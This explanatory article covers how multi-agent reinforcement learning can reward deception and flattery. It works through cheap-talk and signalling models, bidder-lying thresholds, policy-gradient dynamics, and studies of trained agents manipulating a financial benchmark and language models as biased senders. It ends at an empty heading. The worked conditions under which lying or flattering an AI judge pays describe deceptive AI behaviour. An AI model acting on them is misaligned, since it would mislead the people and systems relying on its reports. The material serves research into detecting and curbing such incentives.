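# How multi-agent reinforcement learning can reward deception and flattery toward other agents

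## Selection pressure, deception and flattery among agents that train together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment and at least one of them learns from a reward that depends on what the others do. Researchers have used it to build game players, robot teams and simulated traders, and more recently to train language models that bargain or compete with each other. In many of these environments, an agent gets more reward when another agent trusts it, misjudges it or thinks well of it. The reward depends only on the result, so a false or flattering message that brings about that result is rewarded as much as an honest one. Training can therefore make such messages more common even though nobody asked for them. Researchers have studied how often this happens, and under what conditions, far more closely for deception than for flattery.

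### Reward, policy and other learners

In ordinary reinforcement learning a single agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and the network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training lets the policy act many times and then shifts the weights so that actions which preceded high reward become more probable. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, the quantity to maximise is

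$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

and each update is a small step uphill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Truth appears nowhere in this. If sending a message is one of the available actions, the update handles it exactly as it handles steering left or right.

With a second agent, whose weights are $\theta_2$, the first agent's expected reward becomes $J_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. The first agent can now increase its reward by changing what the second one does, which depends on what the second one sees and hears. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a clear example from simulated finance. Shearer and co-authors trained an agent to maximise profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled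 other participants about the state of the market.

The second agent may also be changing. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, finds the best policy for a lone agent under modest conditions. But Hammond and colleagues note that when several agents with partly conflicting interests use it, they can cycle through strategies without ever settling. This can undermine rules meant to reward honesty. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so a bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. Yet the survey cites a 2024 analysis by Paes Leme and co-authors in which automated bidders in such auctions could fail to converge on bidding their true values, even though honest bidding is an equilibrium.

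Co-players are the other agents in the environment, whether they learn or stay fixed. In self-play, which was central to the Go program AlphaGo, the co-players are copies or earlier versions of the agent itself. Mixed-motive settings, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, matter most for deception and flattery. Agents gain little from misleading a partner whose interests they fully share, and a partner whose interests are wholly opposed to theirs has little reason to believe them.

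### Selection pressure and its two routes

Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape how a system evolves by influencing how it adapts to the demands of its environment. These forces determine which characteristics thrive and which disappear. The survey separates them from competitive pressures, which can exist even where adaptation is impossible. For example, two fixed pricing programs on the same marketplace compete for customers, but if nobody retrains or replaces them, the competition does not change how they behave. To show that competition selects for a behaviour, one therefore has to find the process by which results feed back into what the agents do.

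The most familiar source of selection pressure is the weight update. If an agent overstates its strength and a rival backs off, the agent is rewarded, and gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting weights) makes overstatement a little more likely. The other source is people's choice of which agents to keep, copy or deploy. Suppose a company tries out ten negotiating agents, does no further training, and copies the two that closed the best deals. If those two overstated their alternatives, overstatement becomes more common in the population even though no agent has learned anything. Hammond and colleagues compare the first process to the development of a single organism and the second to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. They add that artificial agents can change much faster than biological ones, partly because prompts and stored text can also evolve,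 without any change to the weights.

The survey considers it plausible, by analogy with human evolution, that competitive training could select for deception, selfishness and similar traits. It identifies this risk where developers select agents on their performance relative to others, so that one agent's loss is another's gain, and where the agents' objectives are directly opposed. This is a hypothesis, and the survey lists the comparison of relative with absolute reward among questions that were largely unanswered in early 2025. It also notes that an agent might become more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably, so honest behaviour early in training is weak evidence that the training does not favour deception.

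### Deception by function and deception by intent

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon explains that many philosophers find this too broad because it would count a white object that looks red in red light as a deceiver, as well as a person who passes on an honest mistake. The traditional definition therefore requires a deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally, while knowing or believing that it is false. Some philosophers disagree and hold that one can deceive inadvertently.

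Neither version requires a false statement. Mahon's examples include packing a bag as though for a holiday to catch a thief, staying silent, and paltering, which means saying something true that implies something false. Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship" was a palter if he meant his listeners to conclude that there had never been one. In training experiments, an agent can learn selective disclosure without sending a false message, and a researcher who counts only false messages will miss it.

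Intent is hard to attribute to a neural network, so one approach is to define it through behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception that Ward developed with Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli for causal games, which are games drawn as diagrams of what influences what. An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. Roughly, it *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would be content with the other policy if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. A signaller deceives a target if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target holds a false belief, and the signaller does not hold that belief.

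The first example from Sahbane and colleagues illustrates the definition. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and a potential attacker sees this move but not the signaller's type. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 more for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. In the equilibrium they analyse, the signaller always defends and the attacker attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, but would get only 1 if it retreated and was attacked. Sparing a defender is the right choice nine times in ten, so the attacker keeps doing it, but when the defender is weak, the attacker is acting on a false belief. If the attacker's choice were fixed so that it never attacked, a weak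 signaller would retreat, because it would no longer need to defend to escape attack. This change in behaviour is the evidence of intent, and identifying it requires no claim about what the signaller thinks or feels.

A second answer is to define deception without intent. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the study of animal signals and classifies a signal as deceptive when the receiver's response benefits the signaller, the response is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the signaller's own. The last condition brings back the question of what a network believes, because it compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's rather than with the facts. In a training experiment, it is simpler to compare the receiver's belief with the true state of the environment, which the researcher knows.

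For agents under training, deception can be defined as behaviour that produces a false belief in another agent and that selection reinforces or favours because it does so. Misrepresentation is the wider term for any false or misleading statement or signal, including one made in error. A language model that invents a citation has misrepresented the literature, but it has deceived only if inventing citations has become a dependable way of getting something from the reader. Chen and colleagues propose three observable signs that misrepresentation has become deception: the signal becomes more frequent when it is more useful to the signaller, it recurs and strengthens in similar situations, and interventions show that it changes the receiver's beliefs and actions.

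An experimenter can measure these things, which is the main argument for the functional definition. The strongest objection is that it may count as deception something that no one would call a plan. That seems acceptable for small networks, because there is no plan to look for. Language models are a harder case, since many write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers sometimes read that text as a record of intent. Chen and colleagues caution that it is uncertain whether the text reveals genuine intention. The causal-game version avoids this problem, but it may be impractical for larger games. Sahbane and colleagues checked for deception by going through every possible setting of a very small game, and they acknowledge that the procedure might become intractable in larger ones. Training experiments can test the functional claim directly and the behavioural version of intent in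 simple cases, but they cannot show what, if anything, a network means by its message.

### Flattery and the management of impressions

Flattery is a kind of ingratiation, the social psychology term for things people do to be liked. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) lists three common forms of ingratiation: speaking highly of the other person, voicing opinions that match theirs (opinion conformity), and adjusting how one presents oneself, for instance by appearing more confident than one is. The third is a form of impression management, which *Impression Management* (Leary and Kowalski, 1990) defines as the process by which people try to control the impressions others form of them.

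Human definitions of flattery usually rest on motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Roos Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car and simply helpful if you don't. Vonk also holds that people often ingratiate themselves without being aware of it, so even in humans ingratiation doesn't require a conscious plan. For a trained agent, reward can stand in for motive. Flattery is then praise or agreement given for the reward it brings, whether or not the other party deserves it. This definition is a little wider than the one in *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which also requires flattery to be excessive. Excess is hard to score, but a researcher can see which messages reward has reinforced.

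Flattery can therefore be true, false or selective. Suppose several agents share a budget, and one of them, the allocator, decides each round who gets what. Another agent tells the allocator that its last forecast was the best in the group. If the forecast was the best, but the agent sends such messages only to whoever controls the budget, the flattery is true. If the forecast was poor and the message calls it excellent, the flattery is false. If the allocator predicted demand well and prices badly, a message that praises only the demand forecast is selective. Du and colleagues treat flattery as close to deception but distinct from it, since it can work by amplifying partial truths and playing down faults.

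True praise may leave the allocator with an accurate view of its forecast but a mistaken belief that the flatterer is a reliable ally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for a statement to deceive about something other than what it says. Whether flattery deceives therefore depends on which belief one examines. Impression management is ambiguous in the same way. EBSCO's reference article on self-presentation notes that a person with varied talents can honestly create many different impressions.

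Flattery can be hard to distinguish from sensible agreement, because an agent has good reason to move towards the view of a co-player that knows more than it does. Atwell and colleagues address this problem in their work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise whoever it is addressing at the expense of accuracy. They ask a language model for a probability under three conditions: with no one's opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The third party's opinion also carries information, so only the extra movement towards the opinion when the user holds it looks like sycophancy. An equivalent test among agents would compare agreement with a co-player that controls some of the reward to agreement with an equally well-informed co-player that controls none.

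That comparison works because another agent's good opinion is worth having when that agent controls something valuable. Leary and Kowalski list approval, assistance, power and material gains such as a higher salary among the outcomes that the right impression makes more likely. Vonk notes that people generally want things from those with more power or status, which is why the typical flatterer is a subordinate. Information is also worth seeking this way. Hammond and colleagues describe it as a strategic asset that any self-interested party has reason to protect, so an agent that has won a co-player's trust may learn things it otherwise wouldn't. Du and colleagues argue that people rarely flatter chatbots because doing so brings no tangible reward. By the same reasoning, there is a motive to flatter an AI system that allocates a budget, picks trading partners or, like an AI judge, assigns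 scores.

### Three checks on whether training selected the behaviour

Before multi-agent training begins, a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people who bluff, boast and flatter each other. If the model then misleads a co-player, multi-agent training may have played no part. Three checks help to separate behaviour that multi-agent training selected from behaviour the model already had.

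The researcher runs the agent through the same test situations before and after training and compares how often it misleads or flatters. Where selection works by choosing agents rather than changing their weights, the researcher has to compare populations, since no single agent will have changed. An increase shows that something changed during training, but not that the reward for influencing others caused it, because an agent that has simply become more talkative will send more messages of every kind, including misleading ones.

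One useful control is a second agent that starts from the same weights and gets the same amount of training, but whose reward does not improve when a co-player is misled or pleased. In the attacker game, Sahbane and colleagues found that the signaller learned the deceptive policy when they trained it normally and the honest one when they removed its influence on the attacker's decision during training. This is clean evidence that the incentive produced the behaviour, though in a game with one move and an attacker whose policy never changed. In their second game, the control removed too much. The signaller could earn reward only by influencing the other player, so it learned nothing, honest or deceptive, once the researchers cut that link. A better control for such a case keeps the communication and changes only which messages earn reward.

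When several agents learn at once, deception may succeed more often because the receiver has become more gullible, even though the speaker sends the same messages as before. Testing the speaker before and after training against the same set of unfamiliar co-players holds the receiver constant. It also shows whether the behaviour extends beyond the agents it trained with. Agents that train together can develop private habits, and a signal that looks like a lie to an outsider may be one that both partners have learned to read correctly. An agent that also misleads unfamiliar co-players has learned something more general. If it misleads only its training partners, selection may still have favoured the deception, but in a form that works only on them.

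## Game theory: when a false signal pays

Training favours a false signal only if it earns more reward than an honest one. In small games, simple algebra is enough to work out when this happens before any training. The usual framework is the sender-receiver game. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, such as how good its own work is, and chooses a message. The receiver reads it and picks an action, which determines what both players get. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of private information among the factors that can lead AI agents to deceive each other.

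In such a game, two strategies are in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own. The receiver must also correctly infer how likely each message is to have come from each kind of sender, given how often each kind sends it. The receiver can therefore be wrong about a particular sender, but not on average.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that do not directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. The sender is free to lie, but its messages can still carry information if the two players want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender that advises a receiver about a single quantity. In every equilibrium, the sender splits the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the true value. Under some further assumptions,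 the messages become more informative as the players' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

The simplest version has uniform uncertainty and quadratic losses. Suppose a contractor knows the true cost $\omega$ of a job, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The client sets a budget $a$ and wants it to match the cost. The contractor wants a budget that exceeds the cost by $b$, the contractor's bias:

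$$U_R=-(a-\omega)^2,\qquad U_S=-(a-\omega-b)^2$$

Full honesty is not an equilibrium here. If the client believed every report, the contractor would add $b$ to each one. The client would then discount the reports, and the contractor would have a reason to add more. Intervals prevent this escalation because they rule out small lies. The contractor can only claim a different interval, which changes the budget by a large amount.

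To find the intervals, consider a contractor whose cost lies exactly on a boundary. It must be indifferent between the budgets on either side, so its preferred budget, $\omega+b$, has to lie halfway between them. The client sets each budget at the middle of its interval. Together these conditions make each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$. If there are $N$ intervals, the lowest has length

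$$\ell_1=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

and the partition exists only if this is positive.

With $b=0.12$, two intervals fit, and the lower one has length $(1-0.48)/2=0.26$. The contractor reveals only whether the cost is below or above 0.26, and the client budgets 0.13 or 0.63. A contractor whose cost is exactly 0.26 would like 0.38, halfway between those budgets. Three intervals don't fit, because the lowest would have negative length. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, even two don't fit, and the messages carry no information. This outcome, which economists call babbling, is an equilibrium at every level of bias, since a client that ignores all messages gives the contractor no reason to send informative ones.

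*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most informative partition for four levels of bias. The losses below are average squared errors. A client that learns nothing has a loss of 0.0833.

| Bias $b$ | Intervals | Client's loss | Contractor's loss | Contractor's loss if the client learned the exact cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
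| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

The contractor is worse off because it lacks credibility. At a bias of 0.12, it loses more than three times as much as it would if the client knew the exact cost, so it would commit to honesty if it could. In this model, diverging interests make the contractor's reports vague, which leaves the client less well informed. The client isn't yet misled, because it knows how the contractor reports.

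Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, showed that with these payoffs a small amount of random error in transmission raises welfare at almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to an example of Roger Myerson's, in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time and releases it in only one of two situations. A reliable pigeon's absence would reveal the other situation, but when this one fails to arrive the receiver can't be sure, so the sender is willing to communicate where it otherwise would not.

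### A bidder who claims to be skilled

False beliefs appear once dishonest senders can hide among honest ones. Suppose 30% of the bidders for a job are skilled. The client can't observe skill, and it hires a bidder only if the chance that the bidder is skilled is at least 0.5. Every skilled bidder says that it is skilled, and an unskilled bidder makes the same claim with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a claimant really is skilled is

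$$P(\text{skilled}\mid\text{claim})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7q}$$

The probability that a claim of skill is true is at least 0.5 as long as $q$, the share of unskilled bidders who lie, is at most 3/7. Among 100 bidders, 30 are skilled, and up to 30 of the 70 unskilled ones can lie before the client stops acting on claims. At that limit, half of all claims are false, but hiring based on a claim is still reasonable. The limit depends on how many bidders are skilled. If only 10% were skilled, at most one in nine unskilled bidders could lie, whereas if half were skilled, all the unskilled bidders could lie.

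The same limit appears in Bayesian persuasion, where a sender publicly commits, before learning the facts, to a rule for what it will reveal. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a receiver follows a recommendation only if no other action would serve it better on average across the situations in which the sender makes that recommendation. Researchers call this the obedience constraint. If the client gains 1 by hiring a skilled bidder and loses 1 by hiring an unskilled one, the constraint is $0.3-0.7q\ge 0$, so $q$ can again be at most 3/7. An agency that wrote the claims for all the bidders and wanted as many of them hired as possible would commit to lying at exactly that rate. A bidder acting alone has no reason to stop there, because its own lie barely changes how clients regard claims in general.

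Whether that bidder gains by lying depends on what the lie earns. Say an honest unskilled bidder earns 2 from smaller jobs. A false claim that wins the job earns 10, but if the client checks it the bidder loses 20 instead. Facing a client that trusts every claim and checks with probability $v$, a liar can expect

$$10(1-v)-20v=10-30v$$

This exceeds 2 when $v$ is below 8/30, or about 0.27. Lying is therefore profitable if the client checks one claim in four, but not if it checks one in three. A heavier penalty would let the client check less often. For example, if a failed check cost the bidder 40, the threshold would fall to 0.16.

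Clients can also deter lies without checks if bidders return for more work. Suppose a client discovers the lie only once the job is done, and all clients then exclude the bidder for good. If the bidder discounts each later round by a factor $\delta$, permanent honesty is worth $2/(1-\delta)$, while a lie is worth 10 now and nothing afterwards. Lying pays when

$$10>\frac{2}{1-\delta},$$

which means when $\delta$ is below 0.8. One successful lie is worth five honest rounds, and a bidder with a discount factor of 0.8 values its whole future, including the present round, at exactly five rounds.

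This deterrent weakens if clients notice only half of the false claims, because the threshold discount factor rises to about 0.89 and more patient bidders lie as well. If exclusion lasts four rounds or fewer, lying earns more than honesty at every discount factor below 1, because the bidder can return and lie again. The same happens if an excluded bidder can return immediately under a new name. For a trained agent, the discount factor is the $\gamma$ set in the training objective, and with a low $\gamma$, weight updates can favour a false claim that a more patient agent would avoid.

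### Why lies depend on honest signals

Both calculations assume a trusting client, but that trust can't last if every unskilled bidder acts on these calculations. At a checking rate of 0.1, a false claim to a trusting client earns 7, so every unskilled bidder does better by lying. But if they all lie, only 30% of claimants are skilled, and the client stops hiring claimants. If a claimant that isn't hired earns nothing, false claims now earn less than honesty, so unskilled bidders go back to telling the truth and the claim becomes credible again.

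The payoff to lying thus depends on how many others lie, which biologists call frequency dependence. Hoverflies' wasp-like stripes, for example, protect them only while birds meet enough real wasps. Similarly, a bidder's claim to be skilled is worth believing only while enough of the bidders who make it are skilled. If a thirty-first unskilled bidder joins the 30 who already lie, just under half of the claimants are skilled. The client then stops hiring claimants, and the skilled bidders lose their jobs along with the liars.

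At a checking rate of 0.1, trust and distrust balance when 3/7 of unskilled bidders lie and the client hires a claimant with probability 2/7. A lie then earns 7 × 2/7 = 2 on average, the same as honesty. Lying is as common here as it can be before it earns less than honesty, but anyone who compared the earnings of liars and honest bidders would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that nothing favours lying.

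In this example, more checking doesn't reduce lying until the checking rate passes 0.27. If the client raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.2, 3/7 of unskilled bidders still lie at the balance point, because that figure comes from the client's hiring rule. Skilled bidders benefit, though, because the client hires claimants half the time instead of 2/7 of the time. This assumes that checks come after hiring and leave the client's rule unchanged. If the client could undo a bad hire, it would also hire less cautiously.

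### Signals that are hard to fake

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a signal can stay honest even when nobody checks it. Employers can't observe ability directly, but if education is easier for able workers, a degree may be worth the effort only for them. The degree then reveals ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail works in a similar way, as a handicap that only a strong male can bear. Alan Grafen modelled the idea mathematically in 1990. In his model, honest signalling is stable because the same display harms a weak male more than a strong one.

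In the bidder example, the client could require every bidder who claims to be skilled to complete a trial project. An unskilled bidder will attempt the trial if 10 minus its cost is more than 2, so the trial deters unskilled bidders only if it costs them more than 8. If it costs a skilled bidder 1 and an unskilled bidder 9, only skilled bidders will claim to be skilled. If it costs everyone 5, both kinds still gain by completing it, and the client learns nothing about their skill. The difference in cost keeps the signal honest. A long, polished proposal may once have shown that the bidder cared about the job, but it is much weaker evidence if a language model can produce one for any bidder at almost no cost.

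This can work without burdening honest senders. If claims are checked at random and only false ones are penalised, a skilled bidder who tells the truth loses nothing. The penalty may also be internal. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) studies senders for whom misreporting in itself lowers their payoff. Blume and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work, in which the penalty rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, equilibria in which reports rise with the truth can converge only to the most informative cheap-talk equilibria. Even a slight penalty for lying can therefore rule out the vaguer equilibria. A language model that earlier training has made reluctant to state falsehoods may behave as though it faced such a penalty, though competitive training could gradually remove that reluctance.

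The situation changes more when senders can prove their claims. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders that can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose each bidder has an official test score, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and can show it for free. If the client assumes that a silent bidder is average, everyone who scored above 50 will show their score. The silent bidders then average 25, so everyone above 25 has a reason to show theirs, and the same reasoning repeats for lower scores. In the end, the client can infer from a bidder's silence that their score is among the lowest. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leads to full disclosure without any rule that requires it.

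Unravelling requires the client to know that a silent bidder has a score to hide. Suppose half the bidders never took the test, for reasons unrelated to skill. A bidder with a low score can then pass for one of them. The averages work out so that bidders who scored below about 41 stay silent, and the client rightly treats a silent bidder as worth about 41 on average. Verification prevents false statements here but not selective disclosure, so a bidder who scored 10 can be treated as worth about 41 without saying anything false.

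### Flattery as a signal about the receiver

Unlike a bidder's claim about itself, flattery is about the receiver, and it brings access, a contract or a favourable rating. Suppose the allocator from the earlier budget example has just made a forecast. An agent that assesses the forecast candidly earns 2. An agent that calls it excellent earns 10 if the allocator responds to praise and nothing otherwise. If a share $s$ of allocators respond to praise, flattery has the higher expected payoff when $10s>2$, or when more than one allocator in five responds.

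The client in the bidder example had good reason to respond to the claim, because it was paying for skill. Praise for a forecast is usually poor evidence of how well an agent would spend a budget. An allocator that cares only about good spending, and knows that everybody gains by praising it, will ignore the praise. Explaining flattery therefore requires the extra assumption that praise improves the allocator's treatment of the agent even when it contains no information that would justify this.

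The allocator might value praise. An AI judge does so in this sense if it gives higher scores to work that contains compliments. Or the allocator might take messages at face value, without considering why the agent sent them. Blume and colleagues note in their review of cheap-talk models that economists have built both naive receivers and inflated language into them.

The allocator may also take agreement as a sign of competence. Suppose it is 80% confident that its forecast was good. Half the agents are experts who judge forecasts correctly nine times in ten, and the rest guess. If everyone is sincere, an expert praises the forecast with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a guesser with probability 0.5. Praise then raises the allocator's estimate that the agent is an expert from 0.50 to about 0.60, and criticism lowers it to about 0.34. An agent rewarded for seeming expert therefore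 does better by praising the forecast, even when it judges the forecast to be bad. This effect depends entirely on the allocator's confidence in its forecast, and at 50% confidence neither praise nor criticism would change its estimate. If every agent gives praise for this reason, praise is no longer evidence of expertise or of a good forecast, and only an allocator that does not account for this will keep rewarding it.

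Checks work less well against flattery than against claims of skill. An allocator can compare a forecast with what happened, but it has no record for testing an agent's claim that the allocator leads thoughtfully. Praise that is true but strategic passes every check. However, an allocator often knows more about its own work than the flatterer does, which should make gross exaggeration easy to spot. It can also reward candour by giving its best ratings to agents with a record of accurate criticism. This would create an incentive similar to the one in a model by Wojciech Olszewski, described by Blume and colleagues, in which some senders always tell the truth and the others want the receiver to think they do too. If that desire is strong enough, the only equilibrium is full honesty.

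### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

These thresholds show what each player would gain by changing its behaviour. They don't show whether a learning algorithm will find an equilibrium, or which one if there are several. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches concepts from game theory with their counterparts in reinforcement learning, makes the strong claim that an informative way of communicating will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium, whatever the agents' architecture.

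That is true of any single code, but a sender can still convey information while its code keeps changing. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies Crawford and Sobel's game with a sender that uses Q-learning and a receiver that always plays the best response to the sender's current policy. It proves that if the sender settles on one policy, that policy must be close to an equilibrium. It also proves that when the sender's bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states, the probability of settling on any of those equilibria is zero, so the sender's policy never stops changing.

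In their simulations, with 21 possible states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for a whole block of high states. For states below that block, it kept exaggerating by switching to messages it had previously used for higher states. Eventually it used the lowest message for hardly any state. The receiver then began to treat that message as uninformative, and the sender started using it for states near the middle. This rotation of messages conveyed more information than the best equilibrium, and both players received higher payoffs on average.

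The result depends on the receiver adapting at once. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a slower receiver would leave both sides with less informative communication, and in multi-agent training the receiver often learns no faster than the sender. Learning speed also affects which game the agents are in effect playing. Li and colleagues argue that over a long interaction the two sides come to know each other's strategies, so the sender acts much as though it had publicly committed to a rule. That can't happen in the model of Calvano and colleagues, because the receiver can't tell when the sender is experimenting with a different message, so the sender never learns how the receiver would respond to a new rule. Commitment makes a large difference for the bidders. With it, 3/7 of the unskilled lie and the client hires every claimant. Without it, the same share may lie, but the client hires only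 some of the claimants.

Language models enter the game with habits from earlier training. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the sender in the uniform-quadratic game without training them in it. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias instead of reporting intervals, so a receiver could recover the true value by subtracting the bias. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows, and telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

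Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when told how many intervals it had. The four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. Following the hint usually made the sender worse off, though, because the scoring assumed a receiver that had already worked out how each model reports. Against such a receiver, the sender does better by telling the full truth than by naming an interval. The models' openness was therefore also in their interest, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do, or learn to do, when vagueness benefits the sender.

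## Learning dynamics: how reward spreads a misleading signal

The bidder example showed when lying earns more than honesty. Training turns that difference in earnings into a change in behaviour. When there is only one choice to learn, we can follow the process by hand.

### How a policy gradient reinforces a lie

Take an unskilled bidder whose policy has one weight, $\theta$. It claims to be skilled with probability

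$$b=\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

and otherwise admits that it is unskilled. (Here $b$ is the probability of lying, no longer the contractor's bias.) The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the client hires every claimant and checks one claim in ten, so that a lie earns 7 on average and honesty earns 2. The expected reward is $J=7b+2(1-b)=2+5b$. The slope of $\sigma$ is $b(1-b)$, so

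$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=5b(1-b)$$

This is 0.24 when the bidder lies 5% of the time and 1.25 when it lies half the time. It is positive for every $b$ between 0 and 1, so on average training makes lying more common from any starting rate in that range.

The learning algorithm works without this formula. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the bidder acts, and the algorithm then shifts $\theta$ to make that action more probable. The shift is the step size times the reward, multiplied by $1-b$ for a lie or $-b$ for an honest answer. At $b=0.05$, a typical lie raises $\theta$ by 7 × 0.95 = 6.65 times the step size, and an honest answer lowers it by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 times the step size. Lies make up 5% of rounds, so the average shift is 0.05 × 6.65 − 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.24 times the step size, as before. At first the bidder lies only because its policy is partly random, but those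 lies earn more than honest answers do.

Lying spreads slowly at first and then quickly. With average updates and a step size of 0.1, the lying rate takes about 170 rounds to rise from 1% to 5%, but only about 50 more to reach 50%. A researcher who stopped training after 100 rounds might conclude that the reward was harmless.

### When the client learns too

The client still gains 1 by hiring a skilled bidder and loses 1 by hiring an unskilled one. If it hires claimants with probability $h$, its average payoff per bidder is $h(0.3-0.7b)$. A client that adapts at once therefore hires every claimant while $b$ is below 3/7 and none once $b$ is above it. When the client stops hiring, a claimant earns nothing while an honest bidder still earns 2, so the bidder's gradient changes from $5b(1-b)$ to $-2b(1-b)$.

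Near $b=3/7$, that is a change from 1.22 to −0.49. The lying rate falls, the client starts hiring again and the lying rate rises.

Both players' gradients are zero at the balance point from the previous section. The bidder's gradient is $b(1-b)(7h-2)$, which is zero when $h=2/7$. If the client's policy also has one weight, its gradient is $h(1-h)(0.3-0.7b)$, which is zero when $b=3/7$. This pair of probabilities is the game's only equilibrium, and it is mixed, meaning that both players randomise.

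Two players that learn gradually may never settle at the balance point. While the client hires often, lying increases. Once the probability of lying passes 3/7, the client starts to hire less, but lying keeps increasing until the hiring probability drops below 2/7. Lying then decreases, and when its probability falls below 3/7, the client starts to hire more again. Whether each player's probability rises or falls depends only on the other's current probability, so nothing pulls either player towards the balance point.

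*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) analysed this pattern for two players with two actions each, who adjust their probabilities directly, following the gradient in very small steps. The players can circle the equilibrium indefinitely when, as here, more of one player's action (hiring) makes the other's (lying) more profitable, while more lying makes hiring less profitable. On one such loop, the lying rate swings between 13% and 73%, while the hiring probability moves only between 19% and 38%. The bidder earns an average of 2 over a full loop, the same as at the equilibrium. The weights used above change the shape of the loop but not this average.

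Larger steps make the cycling worse because each one overshoots the curve. If both players adjust their probabilities directly with a step size of 0.1, the loop roughly doubles in size every 29 updates until it reaches the edge of the possible range. A researcher who tests a single saved version of the bidder could therefore find almost any lying rate. Testing many versions from the same run would show whether the rate is rising, falling or cycling.

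More general theorems also give reason to doubt that learners will settle at a mixed equilibrium. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) studied follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms, which favour the actions with the best record so far but keep some randomness. They proved that an equilibrium can be stable and attract these learners only if each player has a single best response. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) extends the result to learners with partial information. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) showed that random shocks bring every player close to a pure strategy in finite time, though the player may later move to a different one. For the bidder, that would mean alternating between almost constant lying and almost constant honesty.

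An ordinary policy gradient is not in this family, so the theorems only suggest how it might behave. But there is simulation evidence from matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners on a repeated version of the game. With exact gradients, none of the 50 pairs ended up playing the equilibrium of half heads and half tails. Most players had nearly fixed strategies that an opponent could exploit.

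The evidence is less clear for communication games with many possible messages. As the previous section described, a sender with a conflict of interest never settles in the model of Calvano and colleagues. But when Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated the same kind of game in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, with a sender and receiver that both learned, the two converged on strategies close to the game's most informative equilibrium. The studies' different learning rules for the receiver may explain the difference. Cycling is therefore a well-founded prediction for the bidder and client, but not for every game in which lying can increase the sender's reward.

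### What speeds up or limits the spread

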